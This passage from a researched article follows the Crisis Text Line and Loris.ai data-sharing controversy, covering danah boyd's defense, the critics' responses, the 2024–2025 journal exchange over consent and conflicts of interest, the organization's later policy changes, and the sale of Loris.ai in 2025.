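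boyd also does not mention Crisis Text Line's public assurance in 2016 that there would be no commercial use, and none of her considerations would have obliged the board to keep it. Overriding consent for a greater good is different from doing so after telling the public that it would not happen. Eysenbach (2025), in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, suggests that this reversal was perhaps the organization's "cardinal mistake", because people who accept noncommercial research on their data may not accept commercial use. EPIC likewise had supported the organization's work on sharing scrubbed data with academics but opposed commercial use, however carefully the data was processed.

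### The questions she put to her peers

boyd ended by asking her critics for advice. She wanted to know:

- how to weigh the implicit consent of people in crisis against uses of their data that could help them or others;
- whether to allow research on what people write in their darkest moments, and under what structure;
- whether a nonprofit can ever pass on what it has learned to a for-profit company, and whether the answer differs for partners, foundations or government agencies;
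- how Crisis Text Line should use its data to serve the rest of the mental health field;
- how to involve the community in such decisions without letting the board escape responsibility for them.

boyd's question about for-profit companies is easier to answer than the one the board faced. She asks about "lessons learned", and few people would object if a counselor taught a company's staff how to calm an angry caller. But Loris.ai also received conversation records.

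Her question about the community points to a gap in her own argument, because each of the five steps leaves the organization to decide when someone else's need outweighs a texter's consent. boyd worried that consultation could become a way to "perform ethics" while directors avoided blame. But she does not list texters among the groups she consulted for the board's audits.

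## Criticism, replies and later changes, 2022–2026

Few critics addressed boyd's questions. Most were writing about Crisis Text Line rather than boyd, and some had published their criticism before her post appeared. They objected to how the organization obtained consent, the risk of re-identification and commercial use.

### Objections to the organization

Crisis Text Line's general counsel had told Politico that every texter gave informed consent by accepting the terms of service. Three days later, on 31 January, boyd, who was then a director, wrote that terms of service are not consent. The organization moved some way toward her position in an update the same day, saying it had added a bulleted summary to the top of the terms and would test better ways for texters to consent without making it harder to reach a counselor. The summary helps only texters who open the terms.

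Jennifer King, a privacy and data policy fellow at Stanford University, raised an objection that better terms would not have resolved. "Using that data to help other people is one thing," she told Politico, but commercializing it seemed to her to cross an ethical line for a nonprofit. *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*, in Popular Science, also includes these remarks. King's view is close to boyd's eventual position, since Loris.ai was the only use of the data for which boyd withdrew her support.

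Privacy experts also told Politico that it is hard to scrub personal records so thoroughly that nobody could recognize the person. Crisis Text Line's first response to the article, *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters*, described software that removed names, addresses, city names, zip codes, phone numbers, web links and social media handles. The organization had designed it to remove too much rather than too little. But a texter who describes an accident covered by the local paper may be recognizable without those details.

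boyd's answer was different. She found it "painful" to hear people call the organization naive about re-identification, and said that the possibility was "at the heart and soul of our protocols". The access limits and contracts existed for that reason. That is a stronger defense than a list of deleted fields, but it depends on the recipient keeping its word. Neither boyd nor the nonprofit's statements mention any check that Loris.ai did so.

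In its first response, Crisis Text Line defended its commercial use of data by citing the privacy group EPIC, which had called it "a model steward of personal data". The phrase came from a letter EPIC wrote in 2018 to support Crisis Text Line's application to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for access to phone location data in emergencies. EPIC had based the letter on a conversation about how the organization scrubbed data for academics, and had not done a technical review. Nobody had told it about the arrangement with Loris.ai, whose license dated from January 2018. Within days of the response, EPIC called the use of its letter "out of context" and "wrong".

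The same response cited the 2019 *Journal of Medical Internet Research* paper on the data enclave as the work of "leading academics". That paper dealt only with noncommercial sharing, and three of its authors worked or had worked for Crisis Text Line. Neither endorsement covered the deal people were complaining about.

Crisis Text Line also said in the statement that it founded Loris.ai "to make customer support more human and empathetic", whereas boyd described it as a company meant to provide training. Staff may have been describing the company as it was in 2022, but it is unclear from the two explanations which purpose the board had approved.

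### Criticism of boyd and her post

The writer Joanne McNeil made the most detailed criticism of boyd herself, in her essay for Vice. McNeil found a letter boyd had sent to the FCC in February 2020, when the commission was planning 988, a short national number for the federally funded National Suicide Prevention Lifeline. In it, boyd urged the government to rely on Crisis Text Line for text messages instead of building its own service. She argued that "a duplicative government-run text line" could confuse people in crisis, and that two services would lead to "fragmentation of data" and reduce what anyone could learn from it.

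McNeil compared this to Uber displacing public transit: Crisis Text Line had filled a gap in public services and then claimed the gap as its own. The comparison is harsh, since Crisis Text Line was free to use and it is reasonable to worry that two numbers will confuse someone in an emergency. The argument about data is harder to defend. A second service would have given people an alternative if they disliked how the first one used their messages, and boyd counted the resulting loss of data as a drawback. In her post, she discusses duties to the wider mental health field at length but doesn't mention the letter.

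The FCC did not follow her advice. Its rule *Implementation of the National Suicide Hotline Improvement Act of 2018* (2022), published three weeks before Politico's article, required text providers to start delivering texts to 988 by 16 July 2022.

boyd did not respond to McNeil's request for comment. On Twitter, however, she had been blunter about her own decision than in her post: "I was wrong when I agreed to this relationship." In the post she admitted to mistakes and reported the board's conclusion that sharing the data was wrong. But about her vote for Loris.ai she said only that she would not have cast it knowing what she knows now, which leaves room for the vote to have been reasonable at the time. The tweet leaves less.

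Few named people have responded to the post's argument itself. Anonymous readers disagreed sharply about it in *Suicide hotline shares data with for profit spinoff*, a thread on the forum Tildes. One called it "a fantastic response" and thought boyd had given a reasonable account of her decisions, though they might have decided differently. A second called it "another corporate apology" that opened with regret and went on to justify everything. This reader also insisted that acting without consent is never ethical, in mental or physical health. Taken literally, that would rule out sending an ambulance to an unwilling texter, so it does not answer boyd's argument about emergencies.

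The same reader suspected that the organization was sorry only because it "got caught", and cited its dismissal of the volunteer who had objected. The dates give this some support. According to Reierson, boyd told him in August 2021 that the organization had already considered the issue, yet the agreement stayed in place until three days after Politico's article. But the board had already frozen the agreement and planned to review it in 2022. boyd wrote that the public reaction "shifted our priorities", conceding that publicity decided the timing.

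As boyd had hoped, the affair became a case study. The Markkula Center's teaching case includes her questions for students. A computer science site at the University of Washington lists McNeil's Vice essay as a course reading. There is no clear record of other courses assigning boyd's own post.

### Two letters from Brendan Carr

Brendan Carr, then an FCC commissioner, wrote to Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai on 31 January 2022 and asked them to end the arrangement "to preserve the integrity of mental health hotlines". He was worried about the Lifeline, a separate service that the FCC helps to administer. According to The Hedgehog Review (2022), he also thought the affair would damage trust in other services that promise confidential help.

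Crisis Text Line ended the agreement that evening. It attributed the decision to its community's concerns and did not mention Carr, so it is unclear how much his letter mattered. Some accounts overstate the letter's authority. Vice described the letter as a request from the FCC, and The Hedgehog Review called Carr the agency's head, but he was writing as a single commissioner and could not order the nonprofit to do anything.

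In March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and asked it to investigate how Crisis Text Line obtained consent. There is no public record of the FTC investigating or taking any other action. Its limited authority over charities may be part of the reason, although Loris.ai was a for-profit company. No regulator has ruled on whether the terms of service misled texters.

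### The journal exchange of 2024–2025

In November 2021, two months before Politico's article, Reierson had also published a 13-page letter about the 2019 enclave paper. The journal received the full letter in February 2022, asked the paper's lead author, Anthony Pisani, for a response, and invited Reierson to submit a shorter commentary. Almost three years later, it published a correction to the paper on 20 December 2024 and Reierson's commentary on 30 December. On 22 January 2025 it published a reply from the paper's authors, a response from Crisis Text Line's chief executive, Dena Trujillo, and an editorial by its editor, Gunther Eysenbach.

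#### Consent

The 2019 paper had said that texters received a link to "easy-to-understand" terms before every conversation. Reierson found this implausible and noted that the same terms gave Crisis Text Line broad control of the data for any purpose. He also named two groups the paper had largely overlooked. Children text the service, and research on children has stricter rules. Volunteers are also in the data because they write half of every conversation, and Reierson wrote, "I am a human subject of study."

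In *Authors' Reply*, Pisani, Gallo and colleagues agreed that the terms could have been simpler but stood by the paper. They stressed that the IRB at each researcher's university had to review the project, including how it dealt with consent and protected minors. They also noted that IRBs often decide that analyzing data without identifying details is not human subjects research. An IRB that decides this does not need to judge whether anyone consented, so the safeguard Pisani and colleagues relied on could be missing from the kind of project the enclave was built for.

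Trujillo replied that the volunteers had all accepted a general policy that disclosed the sharing of data with researchers, and that their acceptance remained valid after the organization produced a separate policy for volunteers. She dates the volunteer policy to 2021, while Reierson says the first one he knows of appeared in October 2022. Both dates are long after the enclave closed, so her argument depends on acceptance of the general policy, a kind of agreement that boyd had refused to call consent.

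Eysenbach quoted several passages from boyd's post, including her remark that she "knew darn straight that no one would read" the terms of service. Her words count for more than an outsider's because she was the director responsible for the research program, and she had assumed that texters would not see the notice on which the paper relied. Eysenbach accepted that a link to terms does not necessarily amount to informed consent. He denied that the paper had proposed such a link as a general standard, because it had also required IRB review.

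He also pointed to later work that set stricter standards than the 2019 paper. In 2024 Herington, Li and Pisani argued that removing identifying details may not be enough to justify research without permission when the people concerned are vulnerable. They said researchers should also be open about how they use the data, let people withdraw it, and give those affected a say in the study's design. Pisani and his colleagues defended a less strict position in their reply.

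#### Conflicts of interest

Reierson complained that the paper had not declared its authors' ties to Crisis Text Line. Pisani and another author sat on the nonprofit's clinical advisory board, and seven more had belonged to its data ethics committee. Pisani and colleagues replied that unpaid advisory work for a nonprofit is not a conflict of interest, and that an appendix had listed the committee's members. The journal inserted a note into their reply to say that it disagreed.

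The paper's *Correction* (2024) explains that the journal's policy had required authors to disclose membership of advisory boards since 2017. The editors found no attempt to deceive and no reason to retract the paper, but they rewrote its conflict of interest statement.

In the new statement, Bob Filbin and Shairi Turner, two Crisis Text Line executives among the authors, also conceded that they had known about the Loris.ai license when the paper was submitted. Pisani and colleagues wrote in their reply that "no one on the Crisis Text Line data advisory board" had known about Loris.ai, but Filbin chaired the data ethics committee. Their claim can be true only of the outside members, who do seem to have been unaware of the company. One of them, Megan Ranney, has said that Crisis Text Line did not tell the committee about it. According to the journal, none of the authors reported any financial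 benefit from Loris.ai.

One omission in the 2019 paper is harder to excuse as a technicality. The paper said that Crisis Text Line had considered a separate company for sharing data with researchers and had decided against it but, as Reierson points out, did not mention that the nonprofit had by then created a different company with access to the data. The statement was accurate because the two companies would have served different purposes, but a reader would naturally have concluded that there was no spin-off.

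#### When Loris.ai began

Much of the defense relied on timing. Pisani and colleagues called Reierson's points about Loris.ai "anachronistic", and Trujillo wrote that the company was formed "months after the pilot ended". The gap was short. The foundation grant ran to 30 August 2017, the enclave was due to close a month later, and Loris.ai became a company that November. Loris.ai did not exist during the pilot, but it had held its license for a year when the paper came out in January 2019.

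Eysenbach's editorial blurs the order of events. He writes that "events that occurred after we published the paper" had tainted it, "when it emerged" that Crisis Text Line had decided to share data with Loris.ai. The scandal did follow publication, but the decision came before it, and Axios had reported the company's existence in February 2018. The correction is more careful and says only that the controversy unfolded after publication.

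The dates determine what the authors could have disclosed. The committee finished writing the rules in April 2017, so Loris.ai could not have influenced them. But two of the people who presented the rules publicly in 2019 knew that their organization had since licensed data to a business.

#### Trujillo's defense

Trujillo wrote that Crisis Text Line "does not and has never monetized personally identifiable information". Critics had mostly accused it of commercializing de-identified conversations, which her statement doesn't contradict. She also said the policy changed because technology and data ethics "evolved rapidly". That is hard to reconcile with the organization's 2016 promise of no commercial use, made nearly two years before it licensed the data.

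The academics insisted that their article "neither addresses nor endorses" commercial use. This did not satisfy Reierson. *Data sharing ethics at Crisis Text Line*, a blog post on the exchange, quotes his verdict: "by not calling Crisis Text Line out they fail the moment." The academics did not comment on how the nonprofit had publicly cited the article to defend the Loris.ai deal. They were entitled to defend their paper, but they could also have said that it gave the deal no support.

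### What changed at Crisis Text Line

On 5 February 2022 Reierson updated his petition to call the end of the agreement "a positive step, but not nearly enough". He had also wanted a public code of data ethics, written primarily by volunteers, staff and people who had lived through crises. The nearest equivalent is Crisis Text Line's *Your Digital Rights*, a statement that promises texters confidentiality, deletion of their data on request, and openness about how the organization pays for the service. The codeword for requesting deletion has changed from LOOFAH to DELETE.

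Since 2023 an IRB has overseen the organization's in-house research as well as its work with universities, according to Trujillo. This was a substantial change, because previously only outside researchers needed such a review. IRB review still does not give texters a choice in advance. Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy*, last updated on 17 April 2026, opens with a short summary and tells texters that the organization keeps a record of each conversation. The separate *Volunteer Terms of Service & Privacy Policy* tells volunteers that the organization keeps their side of the conversations too.

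Crisis Text Line's *Code of Conduct* also forbids using third-party AI with texter conversations "for any purpose". Volunteers may not paste messages into a chatbot, ask one to draft a reply, or ask one about the organization's policies. The rule protects texters from a kind of leak that few people were thinking about in 2017, and it fits boyd's old principle that humans should conduct the conversations. It does not cover software that the organization runs itself.

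In August 2026 Crisis Text Line (2026) announced a partnership with the Youth AI Safety Institute, run by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, to help test how AI products respond to young people at risk. An official at the institute said that Crisis Text Line had learned from "millions of crisis conversations" how young people signal distress. The official described the contribution as experience, not a transfer of records. That is closer to the "lessons learned" in boyd's question than to the Loris.ai deal.

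It is hard to tell whether the affair permanently damaged trust. The Hedgehog Review wrote in April 2022 that the damage "could not be undone". The total number of conversations rose from 6.7 million at the time of Politico's article to the nearly 10 million given in Trujillo's response. People kept texting, but the totals don't show how many decided not to, or how many texted but held something back.

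### What became of Loris.ai

Loris.ai stayed in business after the scandal, and the analytics company Contentsquare (2025) agreed on 30 July 2025 to buy it, completing the purchase on 23 October. By then Loris.ai was selling software that analyzed all of a business's customer conversations, including those handled by AI agents. In its announcement, Contentsquare noted that Loris.ai had been the subject of a Harvard Business School case study but did not mention Crisis Text Line.

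Nobody has publicly established whether Loris.ai kept models built with crisis conversations, and Crisis Text Line's statements about deletion cover only data. McNeil noted in 2022 that nobody had commented on the products Loris.ai had already made. A reader in the Tildes thread said the company would not delete its existing models, but gave no source. Contentsquare says the models have been "proven on more than half a billion interactions", so any influence from the crisis data may now be small. An outsider would also find it very difficult to detect.

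It is also unclear what happened to Crisis Text Line's 5.3 million shares in Loris.ai. Trujillo wrote that the nonprofit gained nothing financially from sharing data with the company, but she did not say what happened to the shares, and her response appeared before the sale to Contentsquare. If the nonprofit gave up the shares when it cut ties in 2022, it received nothing from the sale, and the financial return that had persuaded some directors never came.

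### boyd after 2022

No public announcement gives the date boyd left the board. She was still a director on 31 January 2022, and Eysenbach called her a former board member in January 2025.

In a March blog post, *Degradation, Legitimacy Threats, and Isolation*, boyd (2024) recommended a Crisis Text Line report on depression, suicide and what young people say they need. She called it "haunting but important" and stressed how many teenagers lacked social connection and community resources. From the beginning, she had supported using the organization's data this way, to publish patterns that others could act on. The post does not mention Loris.ai or her years on the board, and there is no record of her later returning publicly to the questions she asked in 2022.
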